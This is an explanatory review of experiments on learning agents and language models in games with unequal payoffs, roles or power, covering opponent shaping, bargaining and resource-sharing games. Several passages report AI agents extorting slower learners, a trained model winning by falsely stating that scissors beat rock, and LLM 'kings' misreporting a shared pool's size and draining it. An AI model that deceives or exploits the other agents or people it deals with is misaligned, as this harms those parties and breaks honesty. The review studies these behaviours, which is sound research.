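Demir and colleagues set α = 3 and β = 0.05 in Harvest. If every agent picks an apple about once every nine steps, the running totals average about 1.5 for high-reward agents and 0.5 for low-reward ones. Each low-reward agent is then 1 behind five others, so it loses 3/9 × 5, or about 1.67, per step, more than three times what it earns from an apple. A high-reward agent loses only about 0.03 per step. In the experiment, the low-reward agents stopped moving and left the apples to the high-reward agents.

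A related method, social value orientation, had a different problem. For each agent, it calculates an angle whose tangent is the others' average running total of reward divided by the agent's own, and it penalises any departure from 45°, which represents equality. With totals of 1.5 and 0.5 in a two-player game, the angles are about 18° and 72°, so both agents lose reward even if neither has defected. The low-reward agent can reduce its penalty by lowering the other's earnings. In Harvest, both types zapped equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that low-reward agents were targeting high-reward ones.

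### Comparing each agent with its own range

Their solution extends the rescaling they used for the two suspects, with each agent's own past results setting the range:

normalised total = (current total − lowest so far)/(highest so far − lowest so far)

If the low-reward agent's total has ranged from 0 to 1 and is now 0.5, its normalised total is 0.5. A high-reward agent with a range of 0 to 3 and a total of 1.5 also has a normalised total of 0.5, so neither agent incurs a penalty. Normalisation therefore changes the standard of fairness from equal totals to proportional ones.

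Demir and colleagues also gave the social penalty more weight for some agents than for others. In Harvest, its multiplier was 6 for high-reward agents and 4 for low-reward ones. Earlier methods required every agent to know everyone's rewards, so they let agents estimate each other's progress from what they could see nearby and what visible neighbours passed on.

Each method was tested in ten trials. In Coins with unequal rewards, ordinary inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but the high-reward agent in particular kept taking the other's coins. With the revised version, both agents learned to collect only their own coins, and they learned faster. In Harvest, the low-reward agents went back to picking apples and zapped less. The revised form of social value orientation closed the gap between high-reward and low-reward agents in time spent out of the game.

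Other experiments gave agents unequal actions. In Coins, after one agent took a coin of the other's colour, only coins of the first agent's own colour appeared for 25 steps. Among independent learners, the agent with this power ended up earning less, because the other agent took most of those coins. In Harvest, five agents had a wider zap. Ordinary inequity aversion increased cooperation but widened the gap between these five and the rest, while the revised version removed the gap.

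These experiments combine all three changes, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from normalisation. The weights also had to be set in advance, and that requires knowing which agents are favoured. Because the range comes from an agent's own history, an agent that has always done badly could get a high normalised total for a poor result.

### Shaping how the other player learns

Inequity aversion changes what an agent is rewarded for. Opponent shaping keeps the agent's selfish goal but takes account of how its moves affect what the other player learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), usually shortened to LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine how two players act, and let V₁ be player 1's expected payoff. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner adjusts it to raise

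V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change that player 2 will make in its next learning step. The calculation treats Δθ₂ as a function of θ₁, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains. If player 1 reciprocates, cooperation earns player 2 more, so player 2's next step makes it more cooperative, which benefits player 1. Two LOLA learners usually arrive at something like tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

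When only one player can do this, the result is very different. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, trained a shaper to maximise its payoff over 100 of its opponent's learning steps, using the payoffs of the two suspects with equal records. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, did something similar with two copies of a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it. Their ordinary learner updated after every 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after 100, so its reward included what happened after the other had learned. Their Prisoner's Dilemma had payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The table gives average payoffs per round:

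| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Ordinary learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (Lu and colleagues) | −1.98 each | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (Garcia Segura and colleagues) | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken (Garcia Segura and colleagues) | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt (Garcia Segura and colleagues) | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In both Prisoner's Dilemmas, the shaper raised the combined payoff but took more than the whole increase, leaving the ordinary learner worse off than under mutual defection. A fixed extortion strategy can't do this to a player that responds well. Lu and colleagues found that their shaper exploited slow learning. It played tit-for-tat until the other player was cooperating, then switched repeatedly between extortion and plain defection, and the learner never caught up. Against an opponent that always played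 the best reply to the shaper's next strategy, the shaper averaged only −0.71 and settled on something close to zero-determinant extortion.

The shaper in the language-model experiment also saw a running count of past outcomes. To check whether this information explained its success, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a similar count to one of two ordinary learners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players still got 1.00. In Chicken, the better-informed player got 2.60 and the other got 1.38, but when the researchers changed the labels on the other player's moves, the better-informed player got 1.00 and the other got 3.00. The new labels changed how the model tended to play at the start, which determined who won. The control was imperfect because its count restarted every 20 rounds and the shaper's did not.

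Whether shaping harms the other player depends on the shaper's reward. In the stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating but each risks getting nothing if the other doesn't, the shaper led its partner to the best outcome for both. In a modified Prisoner's Dilemma that gave the shaper a payoff of 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, the shaper brought about that outcome in every run, and the ordinary learner's payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.86. These results come from five runs per game with one small model that could output only a single token per move.

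A player that learns can also gain an advantage over a more capable one that doesn't. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, run with low reasoning effort. Each player privately drew rock, paper or scissors, and each coin was worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchanged messages and then proposed how to divide the coins. Both could expect to win the draw equally often, so equal payoffs are a natural baseline. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to earn more than the larger one, sometimes by stating that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted.

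The same training led the learner to cooperate with a fixed opponent that reciprocated, because cooperation was then its best option. Piche and colleagues had produced this opponent with Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping. It favours moves that help the other player when the agent's own recent results have been good, and moves that hurt the other player when those results have been bad. The method isn't fully reliable, since two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play.

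### When both players shape

If both players can shape, neither has the advantage, and the outcome depends on how they learned. Two of Lu's shapers averaged −1.01 each, almost full cooperation, after training against ordinary learners that were gradually replaced with other shapers. Two LOLA learners did far worse in Chicken, averaging −85.96 in a version where each player loses 100 in a crash. Each assumes that the other is an ordinary learner that will give way, so both drive straight. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant".

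Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explain how extortion can lead to cooperation. A shaper, an agent that takes into account how others learn, discovers that it can extort ordinary learners when it trains against them. When two such agents meet, each one's extortion makes it profitable for the other to cooperate more. As both adjust, they move towards full cooperation. A group made up only of shapers stayed in mutual defection, so ordinary learners had to be present for cooperation to start.

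Being shaped can also leave the weaker side better off. In a game where two agents pick apples and must clean a river to keep the apples growing, Meulemans's shapers got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning. Those learners still earned more than they did against agents trained with other methods, partly because the two sides zapped each other less.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that the same agent can both extort and be extorted. Their agents played half of their games against each other and half against opponents with random fixed strategies, without knowing which kind they faced. To do well, an agent had to work out its opponent's strategy and adapt within the 100 rounds of a game. Adapting this way made it vulnerable to extortion, and when two such agents put pressure on each other, they came to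 cooperate. When the researchers revealed who the opponent was or removed the fixed-strategy opponents, the agents ended up defecting against each other. The result held across ten runs.

### One faction sees more

Selection can also act on written rules while a model's parameters stay the same. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave each of two factions of three LLM agents, Blue and Red, its own "constitution", an ordered list of rules. Over 30 generations, GPT-OSS-120B proposed changes to each list, and an evolutionary search selected versions that did well against the current opponent. In their information experiment, the agents spent 40 turns on an 8 × 8 grid, gathering resources for building projects, and could attack or steal. Blue began with cooperative rules and Red with rules to hoard and to sabotage its opponents.

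A faction's score rose with productivity and survival and fell with attacks on its own members. Red's advantage is its score minus Blue's. In one condition, both factions saw the action logs of all six agents. In the other, Red still saw all six logs, but Blue saw only those of its own three agents.

| Generation | Red's advantage, equal information | Red's advantage, only Red sees all logs |
|---|---|---|
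| 1 | −0.225 | +0.264 |
| 10 | −0.034 | −0.038 |
| 20 | −0.033 | +0.503 |
| 25 | +0.256 | +0.111 |
| 30 | +0.267 | +0.415 |

Red finished ahead in both conditions, and its lead was 0.148 larger when only it had full information. This difference is weak evidence, because Kumar and colleagues ran each condition once, scored each generation on two random seeds and did not measure how much results vary between runs. Red's lead also changed by more than 0.148 within the unequal condition, falling by 0.39 between generations 20 and 25 and then rising by 0.30. Red led in 25 of 30 generations with unequal information, while Blue led for most of the equal run. This is more suggestive, but each constitution descends from the one before it, so the generations are not 30 independent tests.

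Blue's final score was almost the same in both conditions (−0.102 and −0.138). Most of the difference came from Red, which scored 0.165 with equal information and 0.277 with unequal information. A third condition, in which each faction saw only its own logs, would have helped separate the effect of unequal information from the effect of Blue having less information. It failed because the language model produced faulty code that later generations inherited.

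The scoring also affected how Red behaved. In an earlier run, the researchers selected Red only on its own score, and it evolved to gather and build, with almost no relation between its results and Blue's (a correlation of 0.088). They then selected each faction on its score minus its opponent's, which rewarded harming the other side. The information experiment used this second scoring method, so Red had a reason to use its extra information against Blue. Red also started with rules for attacking. The same model might use the information quite differently without that scoring and those rules.

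## Language models in small games with unequal payoffs or roles

A general-purpose language model plays a game by reading a description of the rules and choosing a move, without reward training on that game. Its play therefore depends on its earlier training and on how the prompt is worded. Most experiments have put such models in equal positions, as *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) points out. The evidence on unequal positions comes from a handful of studies, several of which used small or old models.

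### Unequal valuations

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied a Cournot game, which has the same structure as the two firms choosing how much to produce. Here the agents are buyers. Each chooses a quantity x, the price of a unit equals the total quantity bought, and agent 1 values each unit at b₁. Its payoff is

π₁ = x₁(b₁ − x₁ − x₂)

If both valuations are 15, the Nash equilibrium is for each agent to buy 5 and earn 25. If both buy 3.75, each earns about 28.1. Two agents with equal valuations moved from buying 5 each to buying 3.75 each in five rounds. Agent 1 cut its quantity to 4 and then to 3.75, and agent 2 followed. When the researchers made the opponent jump to 5.625, agent 1 raised its quantity to 5. It returned to 3.75 after the opponent cut back. Cooperation weakened in round 9 of 10 and ended in round 10.

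The researchers then varied the gap between b₁ and b₂. The agents still behaved as if they were equal when the gap was small, but each essentially played its best response when the gap was large. The change was sudden, but Yao and colleagues don't report the gap at which it happened.

That number matters because even a small gap in valuations gives the favoured agent a selfish reason to stop buying equal amounts. With valuations of 16 and 14, best responses lead to quantities of 6 and 4 and payoffs of 36 and 16. If both agents buy 3.75 instead, they earn about 31.9 and 24.4, so agent 1 is worse off. When the valuations average 15, agent 1 gains from buying 3.75 each only if the gap is below about 0.9. Self-interest alone would explain a switch near that point, but if the switch came at a much larger gap, the favoured agent would have been giving up money to keep the quantities equal.

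Yao and colleagues describe the agents' choices with a fitted payoff function. For two players, agent 1 acts as if it were maximising

V₁ = π₁ + θπ̂₂ − (γ/2)(x₁ − x₂)²

where π̂₂ is its estimate of the other's payoff. The weight θ represents trust. It rose from 0 to 1 as the equal agents began to cooperate, fell to zero after the opponent's jump, and declined as the last round approached. The weight γ represents a dislike of unequal quantities. In the fitted model, γ drops to zero once matching the opponent costs too much compared with playing the best response.

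For an agent with valuation b facing an opponent who buys x, that cost is (b − 3x)²/4. At x = 3.75, it is about 3.5 when b = 15, 5.6 when b = 16 and 19 when b = 20. The cost rises smoothly, so the sudden change comes from a cut-off that the researchers added to the model after seeing the behaviour. The two weights are also hard to separate, because each round gives only one quantity from which to infer both. The published calculations fix one weight to find the other.

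Private information could also explain the change. The agents didn't know each other's valuations, and their written reasoning shows that each assumed the other's was like its own. A large gap between the valuations makes that assumption visibly wrong, and in the fitted model the agent then stops giving weight to the other's payoff, which it can't estimate. Telling both agents both valuations would help separate this explanation from a limit on how much of its own payoff an agent will give up for equality.

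The prompts also strongly affected how the agents played. Agents told to maximise their payoff for the current round reached the Nash equilibrium, while those told only to maximise their total over all rounds changed their moves very slowly. The paper prints the cooperative prompt for a related game, in which agents bid for a shared resource. That prompt stated that everyone would profit if they all lowered their bids, and instructed the agent to signal with a low bid, match an opponent who did the same and punish one who exploited it. These instructions are close to tit-for-tat, so the experiment is better evidence about when agents abandon a suggested arrangement than about whether they would find one themselves.

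The agents ran on Gemini Pro, for which the paper cites the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card. Yao and colleagues report similar results from other models with long context windows but do not name them. Nobody appears to have repeated the unequal version on a newer generation of models.

### A larger prize for one player

Newer models have played a different unequal game. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, used a version of matching pennies in which one player, Row, wins by matching the other's choice, and Column wins by avoiding a match. In the most unequal version, with a base prize of $10, the payoffs were as follows, with Row's first:

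| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Row plays bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

In equilibrium, Row plays top half the time, because any other frequency would give Column a reason to favour one side. Column plays left only one time in eight, to offset the attraction of the $80 prize for Row. Raising that prize should therefore change Column's play but not Row's.

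The six models Foster tested (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open-weight models) did nearly the opposite. With reasoning turned on, all six played top in at least 95% of replies as Row, close to the 96% of people who did so in the experiment Foster adapted. As Column, most models played left less often when Row's prize doubled but hardly changed when it doubled again, with GPT-6 Luna still playing left 23% of the time.

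Always playing top earns Row about $26 against a Column that plays left that often, compared with $18.75 in equilibrium. The larger prize stops helping Row if Column notices that Row always plays top and switches to always playing right, which leaves Row with $10 and gives Column $20.

### Whose favourite wins

In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. The rules favour neither player, but whenever they match, one earns more than the other. In a common version, matching on option A pays the first player 10 and the second 7, matching on option B pays them 7 and 10, and a mismatch pays nothing. In the mixed equilibrium, where the players randomise independently, they match 48% of the time and average about 4.1 each. If they take turns getting their preferred option, they average 8.5 each. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes turn-taking as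 the fully efficient and fair outcome in a closely related game, where the players have to choose *different* options.

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 didn't take turns with GPT-3.5. It kept choosing the option it preferred and only occasionally gave way. It also did badly against a simple program that alternated between the two options. When the researchers changed the payoffs, GPT-4 settled on whichever option it now preferred. Rewording the prompts didn't help, but GPT-4 did better when the prompt asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing.

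Later models learned to match more often, though not reliably. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated fairly well from the first round and almost perfectly by the last. GPT-4o began by mismatching and reached moderate coordination, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues let agents exchange a message before each choice. GPT-4o improved less over ten rounds with messages than without them. Llama 4 Maverick became slightly less coordinated over time with messages and slightly more coordinated without them. The prompts gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality, so these results may not show how the models would behave by default.

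In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two copies of one model played a single round without exchanging messages, knowing that they were copies. A score of 0 matched the total payoff in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, and 1 was the best possible total. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in Battle of the Sexes and two other games, among its weakest results. The small open-weight model Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88. With payoffs of 3 and 2 for matching and nothing for a mismatch, that would mean matching only about 6% of the time. Identical reasoning helps players who are in the same position and need to do the same thing, but here their positions differ, so they mismatch every time if both insist on their favourite or both give way.

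All three studies report how often the players matched or how much they earned together, and neither measure shows whose favourite they chose. A pair that always picks A has the same combined payoff as a pair that takes turns. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on this game, but its published coordination rates (0.62 to 0.85) pool this game with others. The clearest evidence available is therefore GPT-4's preference for its own option, and GPT-4 is several generations old. There is no comparable evidence that newer models have learned to take turns.

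### Offers and rejections

In theory, the proposer in an ultimatum game can keep almost everything. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) asked six models how they would divide sums between $10 and $10,000. The prompts varied whether the other player was a person or an AI, and whether the model was playing for itself or advising someone. In separate prompts, the models stated the smallest share they would accept.

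The first four columns of numbers below give the offer as a percentage of the total when models play for themselves. They come from Araujo and Uhlig's most detailed regression. The last column gives the average minimum across all conditions.

| Model | Offer to an AI, $10 | Offer to an AI, $10,000 | Offer to a person, $10 | Offer to a person, $10,000 | Minimum accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
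| GPT-5 mini | 9 | 6 | 17 | 19 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 54 | 6 | 50 | 50 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 | 5 | 11 | 29 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92 | 100 | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 | 32 | 81 | 84 | 36 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 48 | 78 | 57 | 47 |

The regression fits straight lines, which put two of the Llama 3.3 figures above 100, so the table caps them at 100. The fit is much worse for GPT-5 mini and Mistral than for the other models.

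People typically offer a little over 40% of the total. DeepSeek and Gemma offered another AI more than that when the total was $10, but almost nothing when it was $10,000. DeepSeek offered a person half whatever the total. The size of the stake shouldn't matter to a player who cares only about money. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) also examines the effect of stake size, in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Llama 3.3 offered nearly everything when it played for itself against an AI, but its offers were about 72 percentage points lower when it was advising a person.

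The minimum shares also depended on the opponent. Llama 3.2 generally demanded at least half, except when it was playing for itself against another AI. When the proposer was a human instead of an AI, DeepSeek's average minimum rose by about 6 points and Llama 3.3's fell by about 15.

These are stated minimums, and the models never received one another's offers. Taken at face value, they suggest that another copy of GPT-5 mini would accept its low offers, but that Mistral would usually reject them, leaving both with nothing. If people reject anything below 25%, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, GPT-5 mini also loses about 60% of what it could have earned when playing for itself against a person. Of the six models, it comes closest to the textbook prediction, which is a poor guide to playing against an opponent who rejects unfair offers.

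GPT-5 mini was the only model from the GPT-5 generation in this experiment. Among the newer models Affonso tested, Anthropic's offered 40% to 50%, while OpenAI's newest offered less. Affonso's games always divided 100 tokens, and most of the strongest models played fixed strategies with one trial per condition. The results therefore don't show whether newer models still change their offers with the stake or the type of opponent.

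### Unequal endowments

*Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a single-round public goods game played by groups of three GPT-4o mini agents. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally, so an agent got back about 53 cents for each dollar it contributed. The three agents had equal endowments in some groups and endowments of $20, $50 and $80 in others.

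| Endowment | Share contributed in equal groups | Share contributed in unequal groups |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 39% | 35% |
| $50 | 48% | 42% |
| $80 | 63% | 44% |

The researchers compared this with a 2016 experiment in which people with $80 contributed less in unequal groups, while those with $20 or $50 contributed about as much as before. The agents followed the same pattern in that only the drop among the richest was statistically detectable, though the evidence for that drop is modest (p = 0.065 in a two-sided test). The paper reports ten unequal games in one place and five in another. Either number is too small to show that the poorer agents' behaviour stayed the same.

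The equal groups, with three endowments of $50, and the unequal groups each had $150 in total. On average, the equal groups contributed $72 and the unequal groups about $63, because all three agents in the unequal groups gave less than the equal groups' 48%. In the unequal groups, the richest agent gave a larger share than the poorest. In the pooled experiments with people, the rich gave a smaller share than the poor, so the simulation matches one human comparison but not the usual gap between rich and poor.

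GPT-4o mini's behavior may also be a poor predictor of how its successors behave. Across Affonso's cooperation games, GPT-4o mini cooperated 50% of the time and GPT-5 mini only 6%. But every player in those games had the same endowment, and newer models don't appear to have played the version with endowments of $20, $50 and $80.

### Trust games and a missing Prisoner's Dilemma

The asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma would be the most direct test of the retaliation threshold, but very few studies have tested general-purpose models on it. Affonso's four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma are all symmetric. The closest study is by Garcia Segura and colleagues, who raised one player's payoff for mutual cooperation, but their models learned by reward.

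Trust games are more common, and their roles are unequal. An investor with $10 sends some of it to a trustee, the amount triples, and the trustee decides how much to return. The investor profits only if the trustee returns more than a third of the tripled amount, and has no way to enforce this. People typically send about half and return about 37% of the tripled amount, so investors barely profit. On Affonso's index of trust, which runs from 0 to 1, GPT-5 nano scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.66. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) uses repeated prompts to estimate how much a model tends to return as trustee before it knows anything about its partner.

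Training and past experience can both change what a model does in the weaker role. *Social Priors* (2026) compares two versions of a model, one trained on prosocial descriptions of AI users and the other on antisocial ones. After ten exchanges in which the partner had repaid the model's trust, the antisocial version sent $7.30 to an unspecified person but $3.70 to someone described as a user of an AI assistant. The prosocial version sent about $8.60 to either. After three exchanges with an exploitative partner, both versions sent nothing. After ten, the antisocial version still sent almost nothing, but the prosocial version sent $4.30, although it had more evidence by then that the partner would keep the money.

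## Language models in groups with one powerful member

In the experiments with people, a king who could take whatever the others had left lowered the group's earnings, while giving one member the power to punish or dismiss defectors often raised cooperation. Two sets of experiments on language models study these kinds of power separately. Borah's simulation, SovSim, gives one agent more power to take, while the Hierarchical Game, from *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, lets one agent fine and reward the others. The two games differ in too many other ways to compare directly, but each also has a version without the powerful member.

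### Why a selfish king should wait

SovSim uses the common-pool game described earlier, with four copies of one model playing for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles, up to $120. If the pool is full, they can take a total of $60 each round, or $15 each, without shrinking it. An agent's payoff for the round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what all four leave.

Borah compares four equal citizens with three workers under a boss and three peasants under a king. As in the experiments with people, the boss and the king move last, but only the king can take more than $30. In a fourth condition, the king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and may lie about it.

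Suppose the peasants take $15 each, which leaves $75. If the king also takes $15, the remaining $60 doubles back to $120, and the king earns 15/3 + 60/4 = 20. It can do this for 11 rounds and then take all $75 in the last round, when there is no future pool to protect. The table compares this plan with taking everything at the start:

| King's plan | King's total | Each peasant's total |
|---|---|---|
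| Take $15 for 11 rounds, then $75 | 245 | 225 |
| Take $75 in the first round | 25 | 5 |

The extra $60 raises the king's payoff in the first round by only 5. One more round with a payoff of 20 would give the king four times that gain, so selfishness alone doesn't explain an early grab. The king must also be ignoring later rounds or expecting the peasants to ruin the pool anyway.

That expectation can be reasonable. If the peasants take $30 each, $30 remains, and the king earns 10 by taking it or 7.5 by leaving it. If the king leaves it, the pool grows to $60, which the same peasants could empty before the king's next turn.

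### Which groups survived

Borah ran each model five times in each condition. A run counts as surviving if the pool lasts until the final round, even if the agents empty it in that round. The last two columns describe the ordinary king condition, without announcements.

| Model | Equal citizens | Boss | King | King who can lie | Average rounds with a king | Share of the remaining pool the king took |
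|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 12.0 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 12.0 | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 11.4 | 26% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 7.2 | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.8 | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 2.0 | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 2.0 | 48% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.2 | 90% |
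| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 96% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 100% |

Averaged over the models, 95% of groups of equals survived, compared with 65% of groups with a boss, 27% with a king and 13% with a king who could lie. The models differed too much for these averages to describe them all. GPT-4o groups survived every run with an ordinary king, while groups of the newer GPT-5 survived none.

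Borah ran each condition only five times, and the effective sample may be even smaller because the sampling temperature was 0, which makes a model's answers nearly deterministic. For several models, all five runs ended with the same total payoff. At two higher temperatures, GPT-4o survived four of five runs with a king. GPT-4o mini failed at every temperature.

Both the boss and the king move last, so comparing them shows the effect of the $30 limit. For the six models Borah analysed most closely, pools lasted an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king.

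The limit reduces the damage one agent can do and lets the others plan for the worst. If each worker takes $9, the total can't exceed $57, so the pool refills whatever the boss does. GPT-5's groups played roughly this way, with the boss taking about $30 a round and the workers about $9 each, which gives the boss a payoff of 25.75 and each worker 18.75. Measured against equal payoffs, the boss exploited the workers, but cooperation survived. Peasants can't protect themselves this way, because a king can empty the pool however little they take.

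GPT-4o's kings nearly followed the patient plan in the example. They took modest amounts until round 11 and about $75 in round 12, reasoning that sustainability no longer mattered. In the example, the final grab raises the king's payoff from 18.75 to 25, and each peasant loses 18.75. The earlier restraint could therefore have been farsighted selfishness instead of generosity.

Human kings took about $48 in total. Kings played by GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5 took much less, while those played by Llama ($60) and GPT-4o mini ($72.60) took more. Borah reports that GPT-4o's kings were the closest to human ones, taking $17.40 in the first round against $18.16, but the human figure counts only what kings took beyond a $30 share. The people also played only one round and had no future pool to protect.

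### How the pools collapsed

The models' written reasoning shows several ways the pool can collapse. In one run, the pool held $78, and GPT-4o mini's king compared its payoffs for the current round from taking $78, $75 and $72, then took $72. This left $6, less than the $12 the pool needs to survive, although the king wrote that it had left a reasonable amount to regenerate. The king finished with 25.5.

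Llama's groups lasted one round longer. In the first round, the peasants took $15 each and the king took $60, leaving $15, which doubled to $30. In the second, the peasants took $9 each, although the group could take only $15 in total without shrinking the pool. That left $3, and the pool collapsed. The king earned 24.5 over the two rounds, a tenth of what it would have earned under the patient plan.

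In other groups, the peasants took the money first. Peasants played by o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 often argued that the king would take whatever they left, so each should take $30 immediately. One o4-mini peasant added that backward induction leads everyone to take the maximum in every round. Borah notes that selfish players would behave this way in a single round, and they would also do so in the last of twelve, where each would earn 10.

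The argument already fails in round 11. Suppose two peasants take $30 each and the third takes nothing, leaving $60. The king earns 20 by taking all of it. If it takes nothing, it earns 25 in total, 15 now and 10 in the last round, so a selfish king who looks ahead leaves the money. The third peasant then also earns 25, compared with 10 if it grabs too. Everyone grabbing is therefore not an equilibrium among players who look ahead. It makes sense only if the peasants expect the king to be shortsighted, as several models were when they played that role.

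Gemini's groups survived because the king took little enough to offset the peasants' overuse. The peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, while the king did so in only one of twelve. As in the boxed pigs game, the weaker players benefited from the effort of the most powerful one.

Borah concludes that the dominant agent drives the collapse, because pools ran out sooner when the king took a larger share of what remained (a correlation of −0.93 across six models). Part of this correlation is automatic, since a king who takes everything in the first round ends the run with a share of 100%. The average share can also be misleading, as with Llama's 40%, which comes from a king who took 80% of the remaining pool in the first round and nothing in the second.

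### What the failing models knew

Borah gave six of the models separate tests of 50 questions each to find out whether they understood the game. All six could calculate the next pool almost perfectly. When they had to choose between taking the maximum immediately and a sustainable strategy with a higher total payoff, they scored between 92% and 96%. GPT-4o mini correctly answered every question about how much an agent can sustainably take, yet its kings destroyed the pool in the first round of every run.

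These tests gave the model the right question, whereas a model playing the king in the game had to think of it unprompted. The game prompts gave agents a formula for their payoff "this month" and never told them to maximise their total over 12 months, so a model that maximised each month's payoff was following a plausible reading of its instructions.

The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the citizens had the same formula. Taking $30 always gives a citizen the highest payoff for the month, but ten of the eleven models kept the pool alive in every equal game. A king's mistake can do more damage than a citizen's, because a king can make the pool unrecoverable in a single move. If one citizen takes $30 while the others take $15, $45 remains and the pool starts the next round at $90. The group can then bring it back to $120 by taking less for one round.

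The word "king" could also have encouraged the models to act out a familiar character. Borah tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by replacing the role names with neutral ones such as "Agent D", and the results hardly changed. GPT-4o still survived every run, and GPT-4o mini still took almost everything.

In every group, the same model played all the roles, so these results don't show how a GPT-5 king would treat GPT-4o peasants. The agents couldn't talk to each other, and the peasants could resist only by taking more from the pool. The models also predate the current generation.

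### A king who can lie

In the last condition, kings played by the six main models misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. The prompt explicitly allowed false announcements, so this is weak evidence of whether the models would lie without that permission.

The kings mostly understated the pool, which can persuade the peasants to take less. In one GPT-4o run, the king announced $100 instead of $120, the peasants took $9 each, and the king took $60 of the remaining $93. An o3 king announced $80 and then took nothing, so its lie could only help preserve the pool. But the peasants' instructions gave the pool's value as $120, and an o3 peasant noticed that the first announcement didn't match.

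Letting the king lie shortened the six models' average run by only 0.7 rounds, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Most of their pools collapsed quickly even under an honest king, so the runs could not get much shorter. The king's share of the remaining pool rose by about nine percentage points, and payoffs became less equal. Gemini 3.1 Flash, which was not in this analysis, changed far more. Its pool survived every run with an ordinary king but collapsed after three rounds in every run where the king could make announcements.

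### A manager who can fine and reward

The Hierarchical Game has five players, who each receive 20 tokens a round for 20 rounds and decide how many to contribute. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the players, so a player gets back 0.32 of each token it contributes. One player is the manager, who sees what each player contributed. The other four are workers, who see only the total. The manager can spend up to 10 tokens a round on fines and another 10 on rewards. Each token it spends comes out of its own payoff and lowers or raises the target's payoff by 3.

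A worker who contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains 13.6 tokens. The manager can cancel that gain by spending 5 tokens to fine the worker 15. If the worker then contributes 20 tokens in every later round, the manager earns 6.4 more tokens in each of them and recovers the 5 tokens after one round. So a selfish manager has a reason to make the others cooperate, although the budget covers only two such fines a round.

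The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* reports that a manager raised Grok's cooperation from 16% to 100% and Qwen's from 0% to between 56% and 76%, depending on whether the manager was permanent, elected or rotating. Those figures overstate the manager's effect, because the groups with a manager could also send messages and the groups without one could not. Another experiment allowed messages without a manager. The table gives its cooperation rates, with the average contribution in brackets:

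| Model | No messages, no manager | Public and private messages, no manager |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% (10.0) | 100% (19.9) |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% (9.95) | 100% (10.0) |
| DeepSeek | 97% (9.7) | 100% (15.1) |
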